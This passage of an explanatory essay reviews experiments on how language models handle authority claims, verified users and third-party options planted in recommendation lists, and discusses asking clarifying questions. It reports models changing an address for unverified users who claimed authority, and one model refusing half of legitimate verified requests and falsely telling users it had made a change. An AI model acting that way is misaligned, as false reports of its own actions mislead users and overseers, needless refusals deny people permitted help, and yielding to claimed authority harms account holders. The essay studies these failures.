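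Five of the seven models never changed an address without a valid check, in 960 conversations each, and acted on at least 98 percent of requests from verified users. These five included Llama and DeepSeek, which had abandoned almost any answer when a user cited a textbook. When they had a trustworthy label and a clear rule, these models were hard to exploit and still responsive to legitimate requests.

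The two smallest models did worse. Ministral 3B changed the address in 36 percent of the unverified conversations in which the user claimed authority. Ministral 8B refused half of the verified requests and told one in five verified users that it had made the change when it hadn't.

The basket game suggests that a label may help less when it comes without a rule for using it. The instructions explained how the program picked the default, but players had to work out for themselves that it was a worse guide when prizes were unequal. At least three models accepted the default regardless. A travel platform that labels the night bus "added by the coach company" would be closer to this case, because the assistant would have to work out how much the bus reveals about the user's priorities. The platform could add a rule, such as "infer the user's priorities only from options the user added". Nobody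 seems to have tested whether this would bring the shift from a planted bus close to zero while preserving the shift from a bus the user added.

### Asking the user

An assistant that can't tell who added an option can ask the user. In the first experiment by Basta and colleagues, models asked a clarifying question in 17 percent of conversations, but the simulated users never answered, so the experiment couldn't show whether asking helps. The models asked least often, in 9 percent of conversations, when users cited a textbook, which was also when several models were worst at telling users who were right from users who were wrong.

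Allowing a model to say that it can't tell is a weaker form of the same remedy. In a small part of *MuSeToM* (2026), models judged whether an event had changed a story character's belief. Adding an option for insufficient information reduced the rate of wrong reports of a change from 41.7 to 35.0 percent, but it also reduced the rate of correct reports from 76.7 to 59.2 percent. The extra option made the models more cautious and, if anything, slightly worse at telling changes from non-changes, since these rates correspond to a fall in d′ from about 0.94 to 0.62.

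Asking the user can do better because the answer adds information. In the earlier example where half the lists come from a third party, the suspicious assistant always recommends the train and is right 60 percent of the time. If it asked "Did you add the night bus?" whenever the bus appeared, it would be right 69 percent of the time. It would have to ask in 65 percent of requests, or about seven times for each extra correct recommendation.

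If the assistant asked "Do you care more about saving money or time?" in the same 65 percent of requests, and users answered accurately, its success rate would rise to 92 percent. Once a user has stated a priority, the assistant no longer needs to infer it from the night bus, so the problem of origin does not arise.
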